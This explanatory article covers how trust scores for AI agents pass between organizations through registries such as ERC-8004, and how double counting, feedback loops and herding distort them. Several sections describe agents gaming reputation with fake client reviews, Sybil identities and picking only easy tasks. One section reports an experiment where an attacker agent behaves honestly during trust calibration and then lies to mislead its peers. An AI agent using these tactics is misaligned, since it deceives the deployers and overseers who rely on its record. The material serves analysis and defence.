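# Feedback loops when AI trust scores circulate between organizations

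## What is an AI trust score, and how does it pass between organizations?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, such as booking freight, writing code or buying supplies. A trust score is a number or grade that one party gives an agent, or the model inside it, to show others how far they can rely on it. In 2026 companies and open-source groups began to run public registries and propose file formats for these scores, so that an organization can look up an agent it has never used. A deployer is an organization that runs an agent or model, or lets one act in its own systems. Sharing scores spares each deployer from having to test every agent itself. But what one deployer publishes also influences what the next one decides, and the results of that decision can come back to the first as new evidence.

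Suppose a freight company needs to clear a shipment through customs, and the cheapest offer comes from a paperwork agent that nobody at the company has dealt with. The agent requests access to invoices and authority to file declarations. The company looks it up in a shared registry and finds a trust score of 91 out of 100, from forty reviewers. The company doesn't know most of the reviewers, what they asked the agent to do, or whether some of them had just looked up the score themselves instead of judging the agent's work. It still has to decide whether to give the agent full access, limited access, or none.

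*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes much the same situation as a hypothetical. It cites Project NANDA at MIT as early infrastructure of this kind. The project is building a registry, spread over many operators, with signals such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts. The study warns that because agents report on one another, they can inflate the scores or collude over them, and no operator is accountable for the result. It adds that nobody has yet seen agents capture shared infrastructure in this way at scale.

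### Reputation, trust and identity

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks from one agent to another, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is private to the delegator, the party handing over the task. The paper first defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that the agent will do the task within its stated limits and in line with its unstated intent, and a paragraph later as a private threshold that depends on context. The two definitions are compatible if trust is a belief that has to meet a threshold, and the threshold depends on the stakes. A score of 91 might be enough for the freight company to let the agent draft a declaration for an employee to check, but not enough to let it submit one.

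A trust score condenses an agent's reputation into a number that a deployer uses to decide how much to trust the agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose using such scores to set an agent's permissions and oversight. Agents with little trust would work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. In routine, reversible work, a score above some threshold could earn an agent standing permissions. In healthcare and critical infrastructure, agents would need permission for each task, with human approval where appropriate. If an agent's score dropped suddenly, its access tokens would lapse immediately, all along the chain of agents working under it. The framework is a proposal and comes with no experiment, but it shows how much an agent's permissions could depend on a score imported from another organization.

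What the freight company observes while running the agent is first-hand evidence, while scores and reports it gets from others are second-hand. The score of 91 is second-hand at best. If some of the forty reviewers were repeating what they had read, part of the score is third-hand or further removed, and the company can't tell that from the number alone.

Proof of identity is separate from a trust score. The Agent Name Service, an open specification still in draft, ties an agent to a domain name, a certificate and a public log so that a peer can check which agent it is dealing with. Its home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, states that the service "establishes identity" and that applications still decide what a peer may do. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the certificates behind secure websites, which authenticate domains,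 "not conduct". An identity check that stops impostors will therefore still pass a genuine but careless customs agent.

Evidence of conduct has to be tied to an identity, because a record of good work is worth little if anyone can claim it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that every agent in a market have an unforgeable identifier that leads back to a verified legal owner. Reputation depends on that identifier, but the paper treats reputation as a separate mechanism with its own ways of failing.

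### Three routes from one organization to another

The oldest route is a direct report from one firm to another. Suppose firm A hires firm B's agent, which passes part of the job to firm C's agent. A has no contract with C and often can't see C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C, then sign a summary and send it to A. Their example summary includes a quality score of 0.87. Because A then relies on B's ability to check C, they suggest that a trusted third party certify that ability. When a job ends, the client can also issue a signed credential recording which agent completed which task, on what date and to what specification. The recipient of such a report knows who made it and can ask them questions about it.

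A second route attaches the score to the agent, which carries it from one marketplace to the next. Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, worked out such a scheme in detail. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body, and it lapsed in September 2026 under that body's six-month rule. The score runs from 0 to 1,000 and uses the last 90 days of activity. Write *n* for the number of browser tasks the agent completed and *r* for the share that passed verification, and write *m* and *q* for the number of paid transactions and the share that settled successfully. Then

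score = 400 × *r* × min(1, *n*/100) + 600 × *q* × min(1, *m*/50),

with each part rounded down. In Stone's sample certificate the agent passed 76 of 80 browser tasks, for 400 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 304 points, and settled 38 of 40 transactions, for 600 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 456. That makes 760. The certificate shows 759, with the second part given as 455 in one place and 456 in another; Stone does warn implementers about rounding errors.

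For agents with up to 100 tasks, the count *n* cancels out of the first part of the formula, which then gives four points per success regardless of the number of failures. An agent with 76 successes in 80 attempts gets 304 points from this part, and so does one with 76 in 100. The certificate lists the counts, but a marketplace that imports only the headline number cannot distinguish these two agents.

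The score determines how much of a buyer's escrow payment the marketplace holds back. The fraction is 1 − score/1250, with a minimum of a quarter. At a score of 759, the marketplace holds about $393 of a $1,000 payment and the agent gets the other $607 immediately. Stone allows for three levels of checking: verifying the signature, recomputing the score from transaction data, or having an auditor go through the logs. Typical marketplaces, he says, do the first. A valid signature is meant to show that nobody altered the certificate in transit, but it doesn't show that the agent did good work. The proposed signature also doesn't rule out forgery, because it uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so any marketplace able to check a certificate could also forge one. Stone acknowledges that the score leaves out several things, including honesty, safety behaviour and anything older than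 90 days.

The third route is a shared registry, where many parties write and anyone can read. The main working example is ERC-8004.

### How ERC-8004 works

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no single party can quietly edit. ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible chains. It fills a gap in existing communication protocols, which specify how agents exchange messages and call tools but not whether an agent should deal with the other side at all. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for one copy of the code, people from the wallet company MetaMask and the Ethereum Foundation coordinate the standard, with co-authors at Google and Coinbase. The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By mid-May, Xiong and colleagues had counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three chains, though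 most entries were placeholders.

The standard has three parts. One of them, the Identity Registry, represents each agent as a numbered token that points to a registration file, which lists what the agent offers and where to reach it. The owner can sell or transfer the token, and since clients file their feedback under the token's number, the new owner gets the agent's record too. Registration doesn't verify the agent's quality. According to the older draft of the standard on Ethereum's site, cryptography cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

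The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. Each feedback record contains the agent's number, the client's address, a positive or negative value, a count of decimal places, and up to two free-form tags naming what the value measures. For example, 9977 with two decimal places under the tag "uptime" means 99.77%. A value of 560 means 560 milliseconds under "responseTime" but $560 under "revenues". The client may also link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment.

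The contract accepts feedback from any address except those of the agent's owner and the operators the owner has approved. The older draft required the agent to sign a permission for each reviewer when it accepted a task, so an agent could in principle withhold permission from a client likely to complain. The drafters also admitted that this requirement only partly stopped spam, because one party could secretly control several identities, known as Sybil identities. A client can revoke a review, which flags the record without deleting it. Anyone can append a response, such as evidence of a refund.

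The Validation Registry is for independent checks. The agent's owner asks a validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator might re-run the job with its own money at stake, verify a mathematical proof of the computation, or rely on an attestation from secure hardware. These checks would provide stronger evidence than client opinion, but the registry is unfinished. Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry on the three main networks up to May 2026, and Chain.Love's documentation marks the registry section as still under revision. For now, a deployer who consults ERC-8004 gets only identities and reviews.

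ERC-8004 has no official score. Each reader chooses how to combine the records, and the function that returns an average requires a list of the reviewers to include. For example, an agent might have six quality ratings: four of 100 from unknown addresses, and a 60 and a 50 from firms that the freight company knows. The average is 85 if the company includes all six ratings and 55 if it includes only the two from firms it knows, and both are correct summaries of the same data.

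Readers are left to choose which reviewers to count because anyone can create an address and write a review. No central party decides whose opinion counts, so selecting by reviewer is the main defence against planted reviews. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* describes the expected practice, in which a reader picks sources it already trusts, such as a monitoring service that probes agents every week, and weights their records accordingly. But the freight company turned to the registry because it lacked knowledge of its own, and to use the registry this way it has to know which reviewers to trust. Many readers will use a ready-made score instead. Quicknode, an infrastructure company, runs an ERC-8004 explorer that shows a weighted average of four sub-scores, and describes this average as its own interpretation, which another service could compute differently.

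Some developers take reputation from the registry but make the final decision to trust outside it. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the developers of a payment tool called OmniClaw report that they read identity and reputation from the registries, then authorize spending with a local set of rules that the agent cannot bypass.

### The loop, and where faults enter it

Put in order, the steps make a circle:

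**observe → score → publish → import → decide → observe again**

| Step | The freight company's part in it | Fault that can enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | It lets the agent prepare twenty declarations and notes the errors | |
| Score | It turns its notes into a grade | Copying |
| Publish | It files the grade in the registry | Manipulation |
| Import | Another deployer reads the grade and blends it with other scores | Repeated counting |
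| Decide | That deployer sets the agent's access and the amount of checking | Self-confirmation |
| Observe again | The checks produce the evidence for the next grade | |

A deployer can skip the first step by copying. If it has read the 91 and sees no reason to pay for twenty trial declarations, it can file a 90 of its own. The next reader sees another reviewer who agrees, with no sign that this one never tested the agent. SATI presents the spread of verdicts as a benefit because ratings made in one catalogue of agents can affect the rankings in every other catalogue that reads the registry. This is a benefit as long as enough raters have tested the agents themselves.

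Trust scores are easiest to manipulate at publication, because outsiders can add entries at that stage. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread notes that an agent can create fake clients and leave itself glowing reviews. Tomašev and colleagues also list the reverse, in which a client gives a competitor's agent valid work and then falsely reports that it failed. An agent can also manipulate its score earlier, at observation, by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, which gives it a spotless record without any false entries.

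The same evidence can be counted more than once even when everyone acts in good faith. In the same thread, the developers of AgentChain, a service that settles disputes over AI computations, describe a single function call that writes one outcome to both the Validation Registry and the Reputation Registry. They also issue a separate signed attestation of the result. They have built this for a test network, and each record is useful on its own, but a deployer who adds up everything it finds about the agent will count one dispute three times. Another team, AgentBond, proposes to post its own computed scores through the function that clients use for reviews. Those scores are based on payments and completed jobs, so a reader who combines them with the payment history counts the same jobs twice. If a service also used registry scores to compute its own and posted the result back to the registry,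 its earlier scores would become inputs to its later ones.

The opposite problem occurs when one agent's record is split across several identities. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* opens with its author's own agent, which runs on three chains and has three identities and three unconnected scores. Merging such records reunites the evidence about an agent, but it also adds another party that republishes other people's scores.

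A trust score can confirm itself because the decision based on it affects what evidence is collected next. Suppose the second deployer spot-checks only one declaration in fifty because the score was high. It will find few errors, partly because it checked so few declarations, and its next grade will be high as well. If the score had been 40, the deployer would have refused the agent, and there would be no new evidence to correct the score if it was wrong. Reid and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which many agents respond independently to a reputation signal and each one's action becomes part of what the next one reads. Tomašev and colleagues mention damping, meaning smaller updates to a reputation after each event, as one of several possible guards against instability, but they don't work out how much would be enough.

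### How AI agents differ from human sellers

Much of what researchers know about these faults comes from online marketplaces, which have scored human sellers for decades. Some of it may not carry over to AI agents. A person who wants a second seller account usually needs another bank account or address, but a single Ethereum transaction created 182 agent identities, the largest batch that Xiong and colleagues found there.

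Human sellers differ from one another, but *Distributional AGI Safety* points out that agents may be copies of a single base model. A careful test of one copy is therefore informative about all the others running with the same setup. However, thirty good reports on thirty agents may all describe the same program, and a weakness that the reports missed would then be present in all thirty agents.

Software can also read a score, grant or cancel access, and publish the result before any person has looked, and the next deployer's software can act on that result just as quickly. An error could pass through many organizations in an afternoon. Among human buyers, who can wait a day and call someone when they hear something odd about a supplier, the same error would have taken weeks to spread, with several chances for somebody to question it.

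## How does one observation come to be counted many times?

A deployer that adds other organizations' reports to its own can end up counting its own observations again. Scores built from plain counts of good and bad outcomes show this most clearly. One of them is the beta reputation system, a long-established method for judging partners in multi-agent systems. It credits every agent with one success and one failure in advance, which amounts to treating all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. It then adds what the deployer has seen. After *S* successes and *F* failures the score is

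*m* = (*S* + 1) / (*S* + *F* + 2).

The deployer can also use the counts to work out how far off the score may be. The standard deviation around *m* is √[*m*(1 − *m*)/(*S* + *F* + 3)], which shrinks as jobs accumulate.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this method to language-model agents that negotiated repeatedly with the same partners, one of whom secretly wanted no deal. The scores reliably identified the saboteur. But the agents kept their scores private, so one agent's score never fed into another's.

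Suppose organization A has watched a customs agent do ten jobs, eight of them successfully. The agent's score is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Organizations B, C and D have never used the agent, but each imports A's record of eight successes and two failures and publishes it under its own name. When A later looks up the agent, it finds these three records and adds them to its own. A now holds 32 successes and 8 failures, for a score of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

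The score has hardly moved, so nothing looks wrong. But A's apparent certainty has doubled, even though nobody has observed more than the original ten jobs. The original counts give a 12% chance that the agent's true success rate is below 60%, while the inflated counts give a chance of less than 0.5%. If A lets agents file declarations unsupervised only when this chance is under 1%, the three copies would lead it to let this agent do so.

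They also make A slower to revise its trust score for the agent. If the agent now fails five jobs in a row, the score based on the original record drops to 0.53, while the score based on the inflated record drops only to 0.70.

### Loop gain

What happens next depends on how much of A's score comes back to it. Loop gain, written *g*, is the share of a change in a score that returns to the same score after one round of sharing. Let *e* be A's first-hand evidence, here eight successes and two failures, and let *s* be the total from which A computes its score. Each round, A starts again from its own evidence and adds whatever the others are publishing. If the total settles, it has to satisfy

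*s* = *e* + *gs*, and therefore *s* = *e*/(1 − *g*).

Adding up the contributions from each round gives the same result. The evidence contributes *e* the first time, *ge* after one round, *g*²*e* after two, and so on. The total is twice the real evidence when *g* = 0.5 and ten times the real evidence when *g* = 0.9.

At *g* = 1 the formula has no solution unless *e* is zero. Each round returns the whole previous total and adds the original evidence again, so the total grows without limit. When *g* is above 1, the total grows by a larger amount each round.

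In the example, B, C and D each republish A's latest total. If A counted all three reports in full, *g* would be 3. A cautious deployer might give imported reports less weight than its own, and the table shows how little weight they would need.

| Weight A gives each imported report | Loop gain | What happens to A's counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.5 | Settle at 16 successes, 4 failures |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Settle at 80 successes, 20 failures |
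| 1/3 | 1 | Grow by 8 successes and 2 failures every round |
| 1 | 3 | Roughly triple every round |

At a weight of 0.3, A ends up believing it has seen 100 jobs, but at the slightly higher weight of one third, its count grows without limit. A would have no obvious reason to prefer one weight over the other. With thirty importers instead of three, A would reach *g* = 1 at a weight of one thirtieth. A weight that was safe when a registry was small can therefore become unsafe as more organizations join.

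The loop's full effect also takes time to appear. At a gain of 0.5, A's total comes within 10% of its final value after three rounds. At 0.9 that takes 21 rounds, so a check after the first few rounds would badly underestimate the problem. These results follow from arithmetic and apply to any system that adds up reports, but there seems to be no published estimate of *g* for a registry of AI agents.

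### Scores that share a source

When ten organizations' scores tend to be wrong in the same direction, they can together provide less evidence than two independent scores would, even if none of the organizations copied another.

Suppose each of *n* scores has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The average of the scores then has variance (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). An average of *k* fully independent scores would have variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

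*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten sources count as ten independent ones when *r* = 0, as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, when *r* = 0.5, and as one when *r* = 1. At *r* = 0.5, even a hundred sources count as only 1.98, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

A correlation of 0.5 between deployers' errors can arise without anyone copying records. Ten deployers might each run a few trials of the customs agent and also consult the same public benchmark, with half the variance in each deployer's error coming from the benchmark. If the benchmark contains no shipments of hazardous goods and the agent handles those badly, all ten will overrate it. Adding more deployers averages out the errors from their separate trials but not the shared error from the benchmark, which a search for copied records would also miss.

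Something similar happens when language models act as evaluators. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models answered separately, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The first five accounted for 1.96 of that.

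The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality were predicted to be right about 94% of the time. When all nine panel members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. More complex ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

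*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers ten open-weight judges with an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a correlated panel can be useful.

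Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture.

These measurements come from AI evaluators on language tasks, so they can't establish a value of *r* for trust scores. Deployers' own records of real jobs may well overlap less. But the findings apply fairly directly where deployers use language models to grade an agent's work, which is likely because it is cheap.

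### Do readers correct for the overlap?

A reader who knows how reports overlap can in principle correct for the double counting. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013) tested whether people do. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, were paid for accurate estimates of a hidden number. Four computers each produced an unbiased but noisy signal of the number. One group saw all four signals, while the other saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each averaging that signal with one of the other three.

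Both groups had the same information, and the second knew exactly how the reports came about. In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Simply averaging those reports gives 9.88, because every report includes the 12. The median estimate was 9.2 in the second group and 7.95 in the first.

In fuller results published later, Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale from 0 (full correction for the overlap) to 1 (no correction). The median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without. With tripled stakes it was still 0.65, and participants didn't improve over ten rounds. The median hides a split between some people who corrected fully and others who ignored the overlap.

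Participants seem to have had trouble noticing that a correction was needed, not doing the arithmetic. When the go-betweens multiplied signals by 1.5, participants undid the distortion almost perfectly. When the experimenters added a hint to think carefully about what the go-betweens were doing, the median fell from 0.68 to 0.09.

The experiment used students and imaginary containers, so it applies to deployers only by analogy. If anything, deployers are worse off, because the participants had a diagram showing where every report came from, while a deployer reading a registry may have only the reports.

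Software may read the scores instead of people, and an obvious precaution is to tell it to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tried this on four language models. Each case had two sources with three yes-or-no reports apiece, and the prompt stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. When three reports from one source agreed, their correct combined weight was 3 if their errors were independent, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they were pure copies. (The formula above gives 3, 1.88, 1.36 and 1. It assumes bell-curve errors and is a little generous to yes-or-no reports.)

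Counting each source once is therefore right only when the reports are pure copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once in all 744 cases where the reports were in fact independent, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when reports were independent and better when they were copies. A reader who saw a label showing a common source would know that some discount is due, but not how large it should be.

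### Averaging round after round

Many services average scores instead of adding them up. An average can't grow without limit, because it always lies between the highest and lowest scores that went into it. But repetition still distorts the average by changing how much each source's opinion counts.

The standard model comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each organization *i* starts with a score *x*ᵢ and gives every organization *j*, itself included, a fixed weight *w*ᵢⱼ, with its weights summing to 1. In each round it replaces its score with the weighted average:

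new *x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ.

If every organization can influence every other, directly or indirectly, and each gives some weight to its own score, they all end up with the same score.

The first round of averaging can be sensible, since combining independent estimates is a good way to reduce error. By the second round, the neighbours' scores already contain one another's opinions, and often the organization's own, but the organization still gives them the same weight as if they were new information. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. They show that it makes a person's influence over a group depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. Enke and Zimmermann describe the updating rule behind it as an extreme form of the neglect they measured,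 but note that an earlier experiment on persuasion bias in networks gave mixed results.

The effect can be large. Suppose a score aggregator rates the customs agent 91, and twenty deployers' own tests give an average score of 55. In each round, every deployer moves halfway to the aggregator's score, and the aggregator moves halfway to the deployers' average. All of them settle at 73. The aggregator's starting score has half the weight in that result and each deployer's has a fortieth, even if the aggregator never tested the agent. Counting all 21 starting scores equally would have given about 57.

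Organizations with their own evidence may not give it up so easily. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this to the model in 1990. Write *p*ᵢ for the opinion that *i* started with, *h*ᵢ for how firmly it holds to that opinion, and *a*ᵢ for how much of its current opinion it carries over to the next round. Then

new *x*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + (1 − *h*ᵢ) × [*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1 − *a*ᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ].

The model reduces to DeGroot's when *h* = 0 for everyone. When *h* is above 0, first-hand evidence influences the score in every round, and the group usually settles into lasting disagreement.

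In the model, if one member never changes its opinion and every other member has *h* = 0, the others all end up holding that member's opinion. The weight they give it affects only how long this takes. Organizations that keep averaging in a registry entry that its publisher never revises could converge on that entry in the same way, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

### Stubborn neighbours among language models

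*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents behave as Friedkin and Johnsen's equation predicts. The groups had four, six or eight agents, and the experiments used six different models. The agents were given 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool, all multiple-choice. Each agent first answered alone, then spent ten rounds reading its neighbours' messages and reporting a probability for each possible answer.

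One agent in each group was an attacker, instructed to present a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view and argue against anyone who disagreed. The agents talked without computing the equation, which the researchers later fitted to the reported probabilities.

The equation fit closely, accounting for between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' opinions, depending on the model and the type of question. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for between 77% and 97%. This test is easier than it sounds, because opinions usually stopped changing before the tenth round. Still, they cite work by another group in which DeGroot's simpler model failed to match language-model agents, so the pull of the starting opinion does seem to matter.

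Attack success was measured on questions that every honest agent got right when no attacker was present. The success rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. In groups of six, the rate averaged 0.65 across models when the attacker was at the hub of a star network, where all messages pass through the hub. It averaged 0.33 when every agent communicated with every other agent, and 0.24 when the attacker was at the edge of a star.

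The equation predicts that order. For example, if each honest agent's final opinion is an equal mix of its own starting view and its peers' opinions, the attacker contributes 58% of the group's average opinion from the hub, 31% in a fully connected group and 23% from the edge. The similarity to the measured figures is partly luck, because these are shares of an average, whereas the measured figures are rates of changed answers.

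Larger groups generally resisted the attacker better, and so did groups whose honest agents were told to be more stubborn and persuasive. But stubborn agents find it harder to agree when they should. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the attacker's influence with trust scores. The system's owner asked the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers, squared each agent's accuracy, and attached the result to that agent's messages as a trust weight. An agent that answered 80% correctly got a weight of 0.64. The other agents were told to treat these weights as the main factor in their decisions.

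This worked for all five models tested when the attacker was wrong from the start. The researchers then had the attacker answer the warm-up questions correctly and start lying afterwards.

| Model | Attack success without trust scores | Frozen scores, attacker wrong throughout | Frozen scores, attacker honest in warm-up | Scores also updated later, attacker honest in warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
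| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The most striking results were for GPT-OSS-120B, whose agents resisted the attacker more than 90% of the time without trust scores but gave in 95% of the time once the attacker had earned a good score.

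Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than with no trust scores. Abedini and colleagues present the updates as an effective countermeasure, which seems to overstate the result for those three. They also tried random updates without a warm-up, against the attacker that was wrong throughout. This helped four models, but for MiniMax-M2.5 the attacker's success rate rose from 0.10 to 0.16.

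In the harder test, the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up, which the researchers call a worst case. They ran the trust-score tests with only one combination of personalities, a very stubborn and persuasive attacker against moderate defenders. The groups were small, and every question had a known right answer that the owner could check. A freight company judging a new customs agent would often have no such answer.

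The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence about shared trust scores, which is that the scores never circulated. The agents exchanged answers to quiz questions, while a single owner set the trust weights and no agent could change them. The experiment shows how far a misplaced score can sway a group of AI agents, but it gives no estimate of the loop gain if agents shared the scores themselves.

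## When do organizations copy a verdict instead of checking it?

A deployer that knew where every report came from could avoid double counting. But even deployers that weigh the evidence correctly can settle on the same wrong verdict by herding, which means following others' published verdicts instead of their own information. An organization may herd because the others' verdicts are better evidence than its own test, or because being wrong alone would harm it more than being wrong with everyone else.

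### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how herding can arise from good reasoning alone. The economist Abhijit Banerjee did so independently the same year. In an informational cascade, each person does best to follow the earlier decisions, whatever their own information suggests.

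Their simplest model fits a queue of deployers deciding in turn whether to approve the customs agent. The agent is equally likely to be good or bad. Each deployer runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, then publishes its decision. Later deployers see the decisions but not the test results. Approving a bad agent does as much harm as rejecting a good one.

The first deployer has only its own test, so it approves the agent if the agent passes. Everyone can therefore work out the test result from its decision. The second deployer makes the same decision if its own test gives the same result. If its test gives the opposite result, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin.

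Suppose the first two deployers have approved the agent, but it fails the third deployer's test. The chance of two approvals is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the agent is good and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it is bad. (The 0.85 is the 70% chance that a good agent passes the second test, plus half of the 30% chance that it fails.) Multiplying by the chance of failing the third test gives 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.179 for a good agent and 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.137 for a bad one. There is still a 57% chance that the agent is good, so the third deployer should approve it despite the failed test.

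The fourth deployer knows that the third would have approved the agent either way, so it learns nothing from the third approval. It is in the same position as the third deployer and makes the same choice. Every later deployer does the same, so a hundred approvals in a row may contain only the evidence from the first two.

If the first two deployers disagree, which happens 21% of the time, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the third. For a good agent, each pair of deployers starts a herd towards approval with probability 0.595 and towards rejection with probability 0.195. The chance that the herd is wrong is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7%, for good and bad agents alike. After ten deployers, the chance that no herd has formed is about 1 in 2,400.

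Adding more deployers doesn't reduce this 25%, because their tests never affect what they publish. If they published their test results instead, the errors would average out. The majority result would be wrong 8% of the time with 11 tests and less than 3% of the time with 21.

| Accuracy of each test | One test is wrong | The herd is wrong | A majority of eleven published tests is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
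| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

The model assumes tests are free. If they cost anything, copying starts one step earlier. After one approval, the agent has a 70% probability of being good. If the second deployer ran a test and the agent failed, that probability would drop to 50%, and the deployer would have no reason to prefer either choice. The test can't improve the decision, so it isn't worth paying for. The second deployer therefore copies the first, as does everyone after it, and all their decisions depend on a single test that is wrong 30% of the time.

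People in laboratory experiments copy each other less readily than the theory predicts. When Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker charged participants a small fee for their private signal in a 2004 experiment, later participants bought signals even when the theory predicted they wouldn't. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites other work in which people gave their own signal too much weight when it conflicted with what others had done. This makes each person's decision slightly worse but leaves more information for those who decide later.

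### Being wrong alone

In 1990 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described a different motive, the desire to look competent. In their model, capable managers tend to notice the same things and so reach the same decisions, while less capable ones respond to noise. A manager who disagrees with the others therefore looks less capable. If the managers all make the same wrong decision, observers are more likely to blame bad luck.

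Suppose an employee at the freight company has to approve or reject the customs agent after every competitor has approved it. The employee would lose 10 points of reputation for being wrong alone, but only 2 for being wrong along with everyone else. After looking closely at the agent, the employee thinks there is an 80% chance that it is bad. Rejecting it carries a 20% chance of being wrong alone, an expected loss of 2 points. Approving it carries an 80% chance of being wrong along with everyone else, an expected loss of 1.6 points. The employee therefore approves an agent they think is probably bad, and would reject it only if they thought the chance that it was bad was above 83%.

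In a cascade, by contrast, each follower believes the herd is probably right, so better evidence against the agent can stop the cascade fairly easily. An employee protecting a reputation needs much stronger evidence before speaking up.

### Copying, or responding to the same news?

Credit rating agencies have publicly graded other parties' reliability for more than a century, and they have strong reasons to protect their reputations. Lugo, Croce and Faff (2015), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, studied 9,242 subprime mortgage-backed securities that at least one of the three big agencies downgraded or put on watch for a downgrade between June 2007 and July 2011. They estimated how one agency's downgrade changed the rate at which another agency downgraded the same security.

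| Agency that might follow | After a downgrade by Moody's | After a downgrade by S&P | After a downgrade by Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | | +141% | +21% |
| S&P | +145% | | +68% |
| Fitch | +59% | +65% | |

Fitch, the smallest of the three rating agencies, usually downgraded first, yet its downgrades had the least effect on the others. Lugo and colleagues argue that this fits the theory of reputational herding, in which agencies pay most attention to competitors with strong reputations.

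However, two agencies that downgrade the same security within a few weeks may both be reacting to the same missed mortgage payments. Lugo and colleagues adjusted for many features of each security, including monthly changes in the collateral behind it, but no list of features can cover everything an analyst might have seen. The weak response to Fitch doesn't rule out this explanation either. Just before the crisis, Moody's and S&P gave identical grades to 75% of the securities they both rated, while each agreed exactly with Fitch on only about 20%. Two agencies with similar methods would react to the same news at similar times even if neither looked at the other's ratings.

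The order of the downgrades is also weak evidence of copying, because one agency can be faster than another without being copied. Moody's tended to downgrade before S&P, both in this sample and in an earlier study of corporate bonds by André Güttler and Mark Wahrenburg.

In *Herding behavior between rating agencies*, Rieber and Schechinger (2019) used the rotation of analysts within agencies to separate copying from shared news. Some analysts are habitually more pessimistic than others, so when a pessimist takes over a company's file, the rating may fall although nothing has happened to the company. If other agencies then lower their own ratings, they are probably following the first agency. In ratings of American and European firms from 1995 to 2016, when a change of analyst moved one agency's rating by one notch (one step on the scale), the other agencies moved theirs by 0.4 notches on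 average. That was about half of the raw tendency of ratings to move together, so copying and shared news seem to have mattered about equally. The method assumes that agencies don't assign pessimists to companies already in trouble.

### Planting a false verdict

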